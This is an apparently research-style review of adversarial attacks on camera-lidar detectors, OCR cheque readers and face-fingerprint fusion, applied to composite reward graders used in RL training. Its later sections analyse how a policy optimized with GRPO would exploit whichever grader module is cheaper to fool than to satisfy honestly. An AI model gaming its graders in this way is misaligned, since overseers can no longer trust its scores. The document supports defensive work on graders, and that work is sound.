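In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six fusion models through the camera alone. They chose the camera because anyone can print a patch, while tampering with lidar takes special equipment. The models also depend less on the camera than on lidar. BEVFusion-PKU, for example, had a mean average precision of 0.649 with lidar alone, 0.227 with the camera alone and 0.679 with both. Mean average precision measures, from 0 to 1, how completely and precisely a detector finds objects, averaged over categories such as cars and pedestrians.

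Two attacks added patches to recorded driving scenes. In the first, a patch one metre square covered about a ninth of the back of the vehicle ahead and was meant to hide it. In the second, a patch of 2 by 2.5 metres lay on the road seven metres in front of a stationary car and was meant to hide everything nearby. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, served as a comparison.

| Model | Vehicle's score, no patch | Vehicle's score, patch on vehicle | Mean average precision, no patch | Mean average precision, patch on road |
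|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The patch on the vehicle worked against all six fusion models. On average, the vehicle's score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 that Cheng and colleagues required for a detection, while the detection of other objects hardly changed. The score fell by 69% to 89% in the fusion models and by 90% in the camera-only model, so the correct lidar data gave only modest protection.

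The patch on the road worked against only the two BEVFusion models. It had almost no effect on the other four fusion models or on the camera-only model. Since the camera-only model resisted the patch without lidar, the four fusion models probably resisted it because of how they process images, not because of a cross-check with lidar.

Cheng and colleagues trace the difference to the network that extracts the image features. Both BEVFusion models use a transformer, which combines information from the whole image, so a patch on the road can affect the features of a distant pedestrian. Most of the resistant models use ResNet, which works mainly on small neighbourhoods of pixels. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, a map of the areas sensitive to attack showed them shrinking towards the objects themselves, but this test did not repeat the road attack.

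The experiments were narrow. Each attack used one recorded scene, with half of the frames for designing the patch and half for testing it. In a separate test of distance, a larger road patch lost nearly all its effect at ten metres. But the attack still worked when Cheng and colleagues photographed three people near a printed road patch and combined the photographs with matching lidar data from the original recording. The average score for the people fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

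### How an error spreads through shared features

Cheng and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified fusion layer. If the image features are $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the lidar features are $b_1, b_2, \dots$, each fused feature is a weighted sum of both:

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \sum_k v_{ik}\,b_k$$

If a patch changes the first image feature by $\Delta$, the fused feature becomes $c_i + w_{i1}\Delta$. Every fused feature with a nonzero weight on $a_1$ is then wrong, even though all the lidar features are correct. The later layers carry this error to the boxes.

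An example with invented numbers shows why an input can matter little for accuracy and still be dangerous. Suppose that a fused feature is $0.2a + 0.8b$, that a visible car gives $a = b = 1$, and that the detector reports a car when the result is above 0.5:

| Situation | Image feature $a$ | Lidar feature $b$ | Fused feature | Car detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs normal | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Yes |
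| Camera blank | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Lidar blank | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| Patch on car | −3 | 1 | 0.2 | No |

The image feature's small weight limits only the effect of each unit of change, and an adversarial patch can push the feature much further than a blank picture does. Switching off each input in turn would therefore suggest that the camera hardly matters, even though a patch could exploit it.

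Park and colleagues found this pattern in AVOD, an earlier fusion model. When they paired the pictures from 600 scenes with lidar data from other scenes, the detector still placed 91% of its boxes correctly according to the lidar data. But when they used matching pictures and lidar data, and optimized small changes to the pictures alone, they could hide 94% of vehicles.

### How the combination changes the weak input

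*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) compares a cascaded model, Frustum-PointNet, with a feature-level one, EPNet. The attack digitally places an object, rather than a flat patch, on the roofs of cars. The object's shape is optimized to mislead the lidar part and its colours to mislead the camera part. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that the attack hid, meaning that the detector no longer produced a box that overlapped the true one by more than 70%.

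| Attack | Cascaded model | Feature-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.39% | 5.45% |
| Lidar only | 34.24% | 5.91% |
| Camera only | 42.80% | 48.64% |
| Both | 55.60% | 63.19% |

The lidar attack hid almost six times as many cars from the cascaded model as from the feature-level one. Much of this came from putting any object on the roof. The optimized shape hid about ten percentage points more cars from the cascaded model than the plain sphere did, and only half a point more from the feature-level model. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that the cascaded model's second network had trained on regions that closely enclose a car, so its training included few examples of objects on top of one. That network also produces a box for every region it receives, so many of the "hidden" cars probably had a badly placed box instead of none.

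By this measure, the camera was the weaker input in both models. The average precision results are less clear for the cascaded model. For the most visible cars, average precision fell from 91.2 to 37.4 with the lidar attack and to 50.7 with the camera attack, so lidar was the weaker input. For the least visible cars, the camera attack did more damage. On the feature-level model, the camera attack did far more damage at every level of visibility, and the lidar attack had little effect.

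Attacking both inputs hid 13 to 15 percentage points more cars than attacking the camera alone. This is surprising for the feature-level model, because the lidar attack alone had almost no effect. If the two attacks had worked independently, together they would have hidden about 52% of cars instead of 63%. Perhaps the lidar features become decisive only when the image features are already wrong. But changing the object's shape also changes the camera image. The camera-only attack coloured a sphere 80 centimetres wide, while the joint attack could stretch the object to 120 centimetres, giving the pattern a larger surface.

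### Newer attacks on fusion models

Feature-level fusion has since come into wider use. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues wrote that open-source production systems had not yet adopted the models they attacked. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes BEVFusion as common in industrial driving software, including the open-source system Autoware.

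The newer studies still test several of the same detectors, so they reveal more about attacks than about later designs. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, attacked BEVFusion-MIT and DeepInteraction with an altered traffic cone. For each detector, they changed the cone's colours within set limits and moved parts of its surface by up to ten centimetres. They then inserted the cone into recorded scenes and used the altered version in one input at a time. The table gives the cone's average confidence score:

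| Input with the altered cone | BEVFusion-MIT | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Lidar | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

The camera attack lowered DeepInteraction's score by 91% and BEVFusion's by 16%. The lidar attack lowered DeepInteraction's score by 33% and BEVFusion's by 46%. The weaker input was therefore the camera for DeepInteraction and lidar for BEVFusion, although both models merge features. The different cones used for each detector may explain part of this difference. The most effective attack on both detectors altered both inputs.

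BEVFusion also lost much less to the cone (16%) than to the patch on a vehicle (69%). The patch could have any colours and had to work in only one scene, while a single cone with limited colour changes had to work in many places. How weak an input appears therefore depends on what the attacker can change.

Shahriar and colleagues changed the timing of the data, not its content. Delaying the camera image by one frame reduced BEVFusion's accuracy on cars by 7.4%. Delaying the lidar data by one frame reduced it by 65.6%, and delaying both reduced it by 89.2%. On MVXNet, an older detector, delaying the lidar data by one frame reduced accuracy on cars by 88.5%, and delaying the camera image as well made almost no further difference.

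A model that tracks cars from frame to frame depended more on the camera. Random delays in both inputs lowered its tracking accuracy by 60.5%, but delaying both by the same five frames lowered it by only 1.4%, presumably because the two inputs still matched. Corrupting both inputs therefore isn't always worse than corrupting one.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, found that blurred or distorted images seriously reduced the accuracy of five models that combine a camera with radar. Radar disturbances had smaller effects, especially on object detection. They attribute this difference to the models' heavy reliance on detailed image features and to the filtering that radar data usually goes through before fusion. They used general disturbances, not patterns optimized against each model. There is also no common scale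 for comparing the strength of image and radar disturbances, so a stronger radar attack might have changed the ranking.

### Defences and their limits

One defence is to train the detector on attacked inputs. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that training against attacks on one input often made the other easier to attack. Training on attacked pictures also lowered one fusion model's mean average precision on normal data from 0.361 to 0.200. Training against attacks on both inputs reduced these side effects but made the models only slightly more robust. Even without such training, their fusion models usually withstood an attack on one input better than models that had only that input.

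In Park and colleagues' experiments, training on attacked pictures cut the hiding attack's success rate from 94% to 63%, but also somewhat reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures.

Other defences check for disagreement. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) trains the fusion step to identify the input that disagrees with the others. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of different models for the same image, such as boxes and detailed outlines around objects. *AD$^2$* (2026) checks for disagreement between cameras with overlapping views and between successive moments in time.

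Shahriar and colleagues built a detector that looks for their timing attack by measuring how well the camera and lidar features match over three successive messages. The detector's AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 when the attack froze the data for a long period and 0.88 to 0.92 when the delays were random. Random delays sometimes left the inputs close enough to look normal.

Disagreement between camera and lidar can show that something is wrong, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, it doesn't show which sensor to trust. There is also less disagreement to detect if the attacker makes both inputs wrong in the same way. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) reports an 85.5% success rate for false objects that appeared in both camera and lidar data, though only in simulation and with a lidar-based detector design.

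Earlier frames may help when an attack has only just begun. Cui and colleagues tested this on BEVFormer, which keeps a memory of earlier frames. The average score was 0.239 when the current frame contained the altered cone but the earlier ones contained a normal cone, and it fell to 0.103 when the earlier frames contained the altered cone too. An object that stays in view can therefore corrupt the memory as well.

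The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that attackers can "target the weakest channel" of a fusion system. The defences it lists include cleaning each input before fusion and using MMCert, a method that proves limits on how far an attack can change the result. The datasets it gives for MMCert contain human actions and food, not driving scenes.

### Detectors used as rewards

The camera and lidar correspond more closely to two modules of a composite grader than to parts of a detector that scores an image generator, which usually has only the picture. The experiments suggest that tests on ordinary outputs can badly underestimate how much harm a module can do. Adding the camera raised BEVFusion-PKU's mean average precision by only 0.03, yet the road patch more than halved the model's precision through the camera alone. Testing modules one at a time can also miss attacks that work only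 in combination. On EPNet, for example, the lidar attack worked only alongside a camera attack.

The combining rule limits the parallel between these detectors and a composite grader. In a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1, an error in a module with a weight of 0.2 can change the reward by at most 0.2. GRPO may still magnify that change within a group, but the module can't overwhelm the others as an extreme image feature can. Learned fusion doesn't guarantee a limit on each module's effect unless its designer imposes one.

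Most of these attacks also hide objects, while a generator normally earns reward when the detector reports objects. In 89% of attempts, Park and colleagues could make their detector report vehicles that weren't there, but this took more than four times as much distortion per pixel as hiding real ones. Hiding objects could still increase the score under some rewards. If a prompt specifies three loaves and the generator draws four, for example, the image gets full marks when the detector misses the fourth. But the generator could get the same marks by drawing three, so it has less incentive to learn to hide one.

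Park, Cheng, Abdelfattah, Cui and their colleagues all had full access to the detectors they attacked, and most used gradients to refine their patterns. GRPO does not use the reward model's gradients. The risk of exploitation is greater with a method like Ba and colleagues', which passes those gradients back into the generator and so closely resembles patch design.

Cheng and colleagues also decided in advance to attack the camera and did not test whether lidar would have been easier to fool, so their results can't show which input an optimizer would exploit if it could change both. Abdelfattah and colleagues' joint attack on EPNet comes closer because it optimized shape and colour together, but its success rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

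## Cheque readers that check each other

In the camera-and-lidar detectors, an attacker could often hide a car through the camera alone, even though the lidar data were correct. The second module has more influence on the result in cheque-processing software. Separate models read the amount written in digits and the amount written in words, and the software flags the cheque if they differ. How much this helps depends on how easily an attacker can fool one of the models.

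### Fooling a single text reader

In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR system. They took 120 pairs of words with similar spellings and opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire", and slightly altered pictures of one word from each pair. People could still read the original word, but Tesseract returned its opposite for 79% to 97% of the words, depending on the font.

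One or two such errors can reverse the meaning of a document. In an email that welcomed an American decision to increase forces in Afghanistan, changes to two words made Tesseract produce text describing a decrease. The errors also caused mistakes in language software that used Tesseract's output. From each of two collections of film reviews, Song and Shmatikov picked 250 reviews in which they had already found word changes that would make a sentiment classifier fail. The classifiers had rated all of these reviews correctly, but when Tesseract read the altered pictures, their accuracy fell to 5% on one collection and 0% on the other. The classifiers' input format and settings were correct, and they had no means of detecting that the text was false.

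These attacks required full access to Tesseract, and the altered pictures didn't fool other OCR systems. One of those systems, OCRopus, first turns every pixel black or white, which removes almost all of the alteration. In the one printed example that Song and Shmatikov show, the alteration had to be about five times larger than usual to work after printing and scanning, and Tesseract generally rejects pictures with that much noise.

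Converting pictures to black and white is not a reliable defence, though. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks on pictures that were already black and white, where an attack can only flip whole pixels. The attacks used the readers' confidence scores but not their gradients or internal workings. Tesseract correctly read 96.5% of ordinary pictures of printed four-letter words, but flipping a single pixel made it return a different English word for about half of the 100 words attacked.

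The choice of pixel matters. For the word "idle", most pixel flips made Tesseract more confident of the correct reading, so random flips would rarely have worked.

Black-and-white pictures don't have to be this easy to attack. Balkanski and colleagues proved that for pictures with $d$ pixels and $m$ possible labels, there is a simple classifier with at least one picture per label that keeps its label after any

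$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d\log m}}{2}$$

pixel flips. For ten labels and the 784-pixel pictures common in digit recognition, that is about 166 flips. The classifier in the proof doesn't read digits, however. When they attacked a neural network that did, seven flips or fewer were enough for 80% of the pictures.

An attacker who can't see confidence scores has a harder task. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that generates the text of a whole page, using only the text it returned and at most 181 queries per page. No attack on the nine test pages met their criterion for success, which required changing almost the whole transcription, and they never got the model to return a text of their choice. On a demonstration page outside the test, the model fell into a loop and produced 27,411 characters instead of 7,775. This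 was a small pilot with few queries, so a longer attack might do better.

Attackers may also be able to change more than pixels. Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, tested systems that combine a document's text, layout and appearance. Attacks that changed all three were among the most damaging.

### Why cheque software reads the amount twice

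The earliest cheque readers used only the amount in digits. Reading the amount in words as well was originally a safeguard against accidental errors. Kaufmann and Bunke's *A System for the Automated Reading of Check Amounts* describes a late-1990s system that reads the amount in both digits and German words on Swiss postal cheques. On 1,500 real amounts, the digit reader's first guess was right 79.3% of the time and the word reader's 71.9%.

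If the two readers erred independently, both would be right on 57% of cheques and both would be wrong on about 6%. When both were wrong, an error would get through only if they gave the same wrong amount. Kaufmann and Bunke note that commonly confused digits generally don't correspond to commonly confused words. For example, a handwritten 1 can look like a 7, but "one" looks little like "seven".

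The rule prevents errors by rejecting many cheques. In *Bankcheck recognition using cross validation*, a 1997 study, the cross-checking system read 43.8% of cheques correctly and made no errors, which implies that it left more than half unread.

To reject fewer cheques, Kaufmann and Bunke's system finds the word that conflicts with the digits and has a second classifier read it again. This classifier receives only a picture of that word, without the digits or the expected answer. The system skips the second reading if the digit reader had low confidence. Otherwise, the system might change a correct word to fit a misread digit, and the two amounts would match but both be wrong.

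### The cost of fooling both readers

Balkanski and colleagues also licensed cheque-processing software from companies that supply major US banks. The software flags a cheque if its two readers return different amounts or if either reader has low confidence. On 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%), they made both readers return the same wrong amount. In one case, the software read a cheque for $401 as $701.

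The next table gives the average cost for the successful attacks in which each reader had at least 50% confidence in the wrong amount:

| Reader | Queries | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,615 | 11.77 |
| Words | 8,757 | 14.85 |

The pictures were about 1,000 pixels wide, so these changes were tiny. Fooling the word reader took only 26% more changed pixels, but more than five times as many queries. One likely reason for the extra queries is that the words cover a larger area, which gives the attacker more pixels to test.

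An attacker who fools only the digit reader gains nothing from it. The software then has $701 in digits and $401 in words, and it flags the cheque. If $c_D$ and $c_W$ are the costs of fooling the digit reader and the word reader, the cost of getting a wrong amount accepted depends on the combining rule:

$$C_{\text{either}} = \min(c_D, c_W), \qquad C_{\text{both}} = c_D + c_W$$

The first formula applies if one reader's verdict is enough, as in the hybrid mathematics verifier that accepted an answer when either of its modules did. With the averages in the table, an attack would then take 1,615 queries, all of them to fool the digit reader, which is the easier target. The second formula applies to the agreement rule and gives 10,372 queries, 84% of them to fool the word reader. If the digit reader became ten times easier to fool, this total would fall by only 14%.

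The sum leaves out the difficulty of getting both readers to make the same mistake. On unaltered cheques, the readers often gave amounts other than the true one almost no probability, and the few alternatives they did list could differ between the two. All the examples that Balkanski and colleagues describe in detail change a single digit and the matching word, such as $72 to $92 or $2 to $3. The query counts in the table already reflect the need to reach a shared target, so getting the digit reader to return any wrong amount at all would probably take fewer than 1,615 queries.

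The word reader was the less accurate of the two readers in the Swiss system, but the harder one to fool in the American software. The systems are about twenty years apart and read different languages, so this only hints that the less accurate reader can be the harder one to fool. But a developer who dropped the word reader for its lower accuracy could be removing most of the protection.

The difference between the 17.1% and the half of printed words that a single pixel changed is not good evidence that the second reader helped, because the two experiments differ in too many other ways. Tesseract read short printed words, and any other English word counted as a success. The cheque software read handwritten amounts, and each query was expensive. A closer comparison is with a digit reader that Balkanski and colleagues trained on amounts from Uruguayan cheques and could fool almost every time,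 although that software was also different and any wrong number counted. A controlled test would attack each commercial reader alone on the same 111 cheques, but Balkanski and colleagues don't report one.

A policy trained against an agreement rule would have less information than these attackers had. The cheque software reported each reader's confidence, so the attackers could measure their progress on one reader before they had fooled the other. If a policy is rewarded only when both readers agree on the target, an output that fools just one of them gets no reward, so GRPO can't reinforce partial success.

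However, fooling the cheque software requires matching errors on two different pictures. Two OCR readers checking a sign made by an image generator would be reading the same letters, and both could read the same malformed letter as the intended one.

### When one model reads both amounts

Banks can now have a single vision-language model read the whole cheque, which makes it less certain that the readings of the digits and the words are independent. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) tested this in *CARLAR Influence* with GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. They named the problem after CAR (courtesy amount recognition, for the digits) and LAR (legal amount recognition, for the words).

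Their most useful test set consists of 124 cheques on which the recorded amounts in digits and words differ, which a cross-check is supposed to catch. Given the whole cheque, GPT-4.1 returned two equal amounts on 12 of them (9.7%) and Claude on 5 (4.0%). Comparing the two amounts would have found nothing wrong with these cheques, although nobody had altered the images to fool the models.

The rates rose sharply when the model had to report the digits even though a black box covered them and left only the words visible. GPT-4.1 then returned equal amounts on 71.0% of the cheques and Claude on 52.4%. The shared model apparently often inferred the missing number from the words, whereas a separate digit reader could have reported that it had nothing to read.

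Choi and colleagues also tried several other ways of presenting the cheques. For these tests they added 119 cheques on which one of the recorded amounts was blank, and counted the blank as zero. The figures are therefore less clear than those for the 124 cheques, but they show how much the result depends on the picture. The table gives the share of cheques for which the model returned equal amounts:

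| Picture given to the model | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cheque | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Whole cheque with coloured boxes around both amounts | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Whole cheque with a numbered grid | 39.1% | 24.3% |
| Close crop for the digits, whole cheque for the words | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Close crop for the words, whole cheque for the digits | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| Digits covered for the digit reading | 73.7% | 49.0% |
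| Words covered for the word reading | 6.2% | 5.8% |

Equal amounts almost disappeared when the model read the digits from a crop that left out the words, as one would expect if the words had been influencing the digits. Covering the words had little effect, so the influence seems to run mainly in one direction. But cropping wasn't a dependable remedy, since cropping the words instead made equal amounts more common. Asking for each amount in a separate request wasn't enough either. When each request included the whole cheque with a box around one amount, the rate of equal amounts was 14.8% for GPT-4.1 and 4.9% for Claude.

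The model may have reported equal amounts because it misread unclear handwriting, not because it copied one amount from the other. Some of the cheques had digits that were hard for anyone to make out. The cause makes little difference to the cross-check. Banks go by the words when the two amounts conflict, so a model that reports the words' amount twice may lead to the right payment, but the bank would still lose the warning that someone might have tampered with the cheque.

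A confidence threshold might not catch these cases either. In a separate run on all 243 cheques, GPT-4.1 rated its confidence at about 95 out of 100 for both fields when it returned equal amounts. Its average confidence over all cheques was 84 for the digits and 75 for the words. Accepting only digit readings with a confidence of at least 90 lowered their accuracy from 67.9% to 63.5%.

Higher accuracy didn't always restore the check. Choi and colleagues gave the models a table of ten worked examples before each cheque. On the 124 cheques with unequal amounts, this raised the share for which GPT-4.1 read both amounts correctly by 23.4 percentage points. Yet the share for which it read the two amounts as equal rose from 5.6% to 8.9%. That rise is only four cheques and may be chance, but the large gain in accuracy clearly didn't remove the problem. For Claude, the same examples reduced the share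 read as equal from 6.5% to 0.8%.

### Why a shared model loses independence

Vision-language models use their knowledge of language to interpret a page, which can override the letters printed on it. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured this on pages with some words scrambled, such as "sdanartd" for "standard". A faithful reader should return the scrambled spelling.

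Each of the 15 systems misread at most about 10% of the scrambled English words, but they made different kinds of errors. The two traditional OCR systems never returned the original word. Of the 13 vision-language models, Gemini-3-Flash never returned it either, Gemini-2.5-Flash returned it in 1.7% of its errors, and the other eleven returned it in 8% to 59% of theirs. Dependence on context therefore varies greatly between models, and a developer can't infer it from the type of model alone.

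In a test where Qwen3-VL-4B had to read one highlighted word, some of its answers resembled neither the printed word nor the original. Most of those answers were other words from the same page. On a cheque, the other amount would be an obvious candidate for such a substitution. Scrambling about 5% of the characters on a page also raised the model's error rate on the untouched words from 0.40% to 2.93%. If one model reads both amounts, damage to one could therefore affect the reading of the other, and an attacker might not have to alter both. Lee and colleagues didn't test cheques or deliberate attacks, so this is conjecture.

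Protection is lost here much as it is in a panel of judges with correlated errors, and asking one model several times doesn't restore it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, had two vision-language models each read invoices and order forms five times to extract details such as dates and totals. A model's consistency across repeated answers was a poor guide to whether they were right (AUC 0.54 to 0.73). Many errors were systematic, with the model returning the same wrong value each time.

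A second model from another developer was more useful. Jin and colleagues built a system that estimates the chance that each value is right, based on its position on the page, a separate OCR reading and other checks. When the two models disagreed, the system chose the value with the higher estimate. On real invoices, it could approve 49.4% of values with an error rate of at most 10%, compared with 39.3% or 42.6% when the values came from only one model.

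Choosing between conflicting values makes sense when the errors are accidental, because it saves people from reviewing every disagreement. Against an attacker, it could lose the main advantage of the cheque rule, because a false value convincing enough to win the comparison would need to fool only one of the two models.

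## Face-and-fingerprint checks and stacked defences

The cheque software flags a cheque whenever its two readers disagree, so an attacker has to fool both. Many identity checks instead compare a visitor's face and fingerprint with stored records, merge the two match scores into one number and admit anyone whose number is high enough. A simulation in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) found that one good fake is often enough to pass such a check, although engineers commonly believed that an impostor would need to fake both the face and the fingerprint.

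### How the two scores combine

Each matcher compares what the visitor presents with the record of the person the visitor claims to be, and gives a higher score for a closer match. Likelihood-ratio fusion then asks how much more probable the two scores would be for the genuine user than for an impostor. It admits the visitor if

$$\frac{p(x_{\text{face}}, x_{\text{finger}} \mid \text{genuine})}{p(x_{\text{face}}, x_{\text{finger}} \mid \text{impostor})} \ge t$$

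where $t$ is the threshold. Biggio, Fumera and Roli assume, as is usual in biometrics, that the two scores are independent within each group. The ratio is then a face ratio multiplied by a fingerprint ratio, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Strong evidence from one matcher can therefore outweigh poor evidence from the other.

The numbers in this example are invented and given in powers of ten. A value of +4 means the score is 10,000 times as probable for the genuine user as for an impostor. The system admits anyone whose values total at least 2.

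| Visitor | Face | Fingerprint | Total | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | +2 | +4 | +6 | Yes |
| Impostor without fakes | −1 | −2 | −3 | No |
| Impostor with a fake face | +2 | −2 | 0 | No |
| Impostor with a fake fingerprint | −1 | +4 | +3 | Yes |

The fingerprint matcher separates users from impostors better than the face matcher does, so the fusion rule gives its scores more influence. As a result, a fake fingerprint raises the total by 6 and a fake face raises it by 3.

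### What a perfect fake achieves

Biggio, Fumera and Roli used a public set of match scores for 517 people. They fitted the fusion rule to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. To simulate a fake, they replaced an impostor's face or fingerprint score with a genuine user's score and left the other unchanged. This assumes that the matcher scores a fake exactly as it would the real trait.

At a threshold that admitted 90% of genuine users, the system admitted 0.1% of ordinary impostors. It admitted about 10% of impostors with a perfect fake face and about 70% of those with a perfect fake fingerprint.

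They conclude that the combined system is no more secure than each matcher alone, which seems too strong. A single matcher that admits 90% of genuine users would also admit 90% of perfect fakes. Compared with that rate, adding a second matcher helped a little against fake fingerprints and a great deal against fake faces. But a fake face would be useless against a fingerprint reader alone, so adding the face matcher gave impostors another way to be accepted.

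The most trusted module was therefore the most valuable one to fake. But the simulation measures only how much a fake helps the attacker, not how hard it is to make, and a module's accuracy is a poor guide to that difficulty. In another of the paper's experiments, eight spam filters performed about equally well on ordinary email. But when a simulated spammer who knew each filter's word weights added or disguised a limited number of words, some filters failed after far fewer changes than others. Changing 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, got all the spam through.

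### What real fakes achieve

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) looked at fakes that people had actually made, in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*. They found that the scores of most fakes lay somewhere between those of impostors and those of genuine users. They model the score of a fake as

$$S_{\text{fake}} = \alpha S_{\text{genuine}} + (1-\alpha) S_{\text{impostor}}$$

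where $\alpha$ varies randomly between 0 and 1. Their measure of a fake's quality is the probability that $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, which means that the score is closer to the genuine end:

| Fake | Probability that $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint in alginate | 0.28% |
| Fingerprint in gelatin | 12.33% |
| Fingerprint in latex | 35.67% |
| Wearable face mask | 0.01% |
| Printed photo of the face | 89.83% |
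| Photo of the face on a screen | 98.75% |

In this data, a photo on a screen was a nearly perfect fake for the older face matchers, but even the best fake fingerprint was far from perfect.

They then tested ten fusion rules on newer collections of fakes, with thresholds that rejected 2% of genuine users. The table gives the share of fakes that each of five rules accepted. The last two columns give simulated results for the best type of fake for each trait from the earlier data.

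| Fusion rule | Real fake fingerprints | Real fake faces | Best simulated fingerprints | Best simulated faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 23.2% | 15.3% | 31.8% | 39.5% |
| Product | 23.4% | 4.9% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
| Minimum | 53.5% | 9.3% | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 37.8% | 3.1% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Classifier trained on simulated fakes | 17.9% | 19.1% | 25.0% | 30.7% |

With the real fakes, the likelihood-ratio rule admitted about twelve times as many fake fingerprints as fake faces. With the best simulated fakes, faces got through more easily than fingerprints, because only the simulated faces were nearly perfect. Which module was weakest therefore depended on the fakes available as well as on the fusion rule. The figures for real fakes are rough because the results varied widely between the 25 runs, with a standard deviation of 21.6 percentage points for fake fingerprints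 under the likelihood-ratio rule.

The minimum rule did worst against fake fingerprints, even though it admits a visitor only if both scores are high enough. This is because real users sometimes get a poor score on one trait. To refuse only 2% of them, the rule needed a threshold so low that it also admitted 3.8% of ordinary impostors, while the sum admitted almost none. A developer who lowers the pass marks of a gated grader to avoid rejecting good outputs could weaken it in the same way.

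### A cost model for passing every check

A simple model separates what a module is worth from how hard it is to fool. The numbers in it are purely illustrative. Suppose that an output must pass every module, and that passing module $i$ costs $h_i$ by doing the work honestly or $e_i$ by fooling the module. The cheapest way to pass them all costs

$$C = \sum_i \min(h_i, e_i)$$

| Module | Honest cost | Cost of fooling, case 1 | Cost of fooling, case 2 |
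|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | **3** | **3** |
| B | 6 | 8 | **4** |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Cheapest total | 18 if all honest | 11 | 9 |

In case 1, the easiest way to pass is to fool A and satisfy B and C honestly, for a total effort of $3 + 6 + 2 = 11$. In case 2, B has become easier to fool, so the easiest way is to fool both A and B and satisfy C, for $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. In this model, optimization exploits every module that is easier to fool than to satisfy, whether that is one module, several or none.

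Whether a module is exploited depends on both the effort needed to fool it and the effort needed to satisfy it honestly. In case 1, C is easier to fool than B, but fooling it isn't worthwhile because satisfying it honestly takes only 2 units of effort. Once fooling A takes more than 10 units, hardening it further changes nothing. The model also suggests that harder tasks lead to more exploitation, because they take more effort to do honestly. Lyu and colleagues' policy likewise exploited its judge only on hard problems.

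Security engineers call this kind of calculation an attack tree, a method that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized in 1999. The root is the attacker's goal, and the branches are ways or steps to reach it. At an "or" node the attacker can take the easiest branch, while an "and" node requires every branch, so the effort adds up. The example has an "and" node with three modules under it, and each module is an "or" node with two branches, honesty and deception.

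Biggio and colleagues cite the old security principle that a system's safety depends most on its weakest link. The principle fits "or" nodes, where defeating one module is enough. At an "and" node, an attacker who has defeated the weakest link still has to defeat the others. The agreement rule for cheques is an "and" node with no honest option, since no honest work turns $401 into $701. A majority vote lies in between. If two of three modules are enough, the attacker only has to defeat the two easiest.

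For a policy in training, a cost of $c$ can mean that the policy produces a suitable output with probability $2^{-c}$. If the modules' results are independent, the probabilities multiply and the costs add. In case 1, the probability of an output that passes all three modules honestly is then $2^{-18}$ (1 in 262,144), and the probability of one that fools A and satisfies the others is $2^{-11}$ (1 in 2,048). A run that draws 512 outputs per step would sample the exploit about once every four steps and an honest success about once every 512 steps, so GRPO would reinforce the exploit long before it had much chance to reinforce an honest success.

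### The same model with a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, an output can earn reward without passing every module, so the order in which the policy improves its scores matters more. Suppose that three modules have equal weights and that each unit of effort raises their scores by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. These gains can be honest or not. With a budget of five units, the best plan is to put all the effort into the fastest-rising score until it is full:

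| Module | Gain per unit of effort | Effort needed to fill | Effort spent | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.10 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to 1.17, compared with 0.75 if the effort were spread evenly. The effort goes to A first, then to B once A is full. C gets nothing until the budget exceeds 13.3 units.

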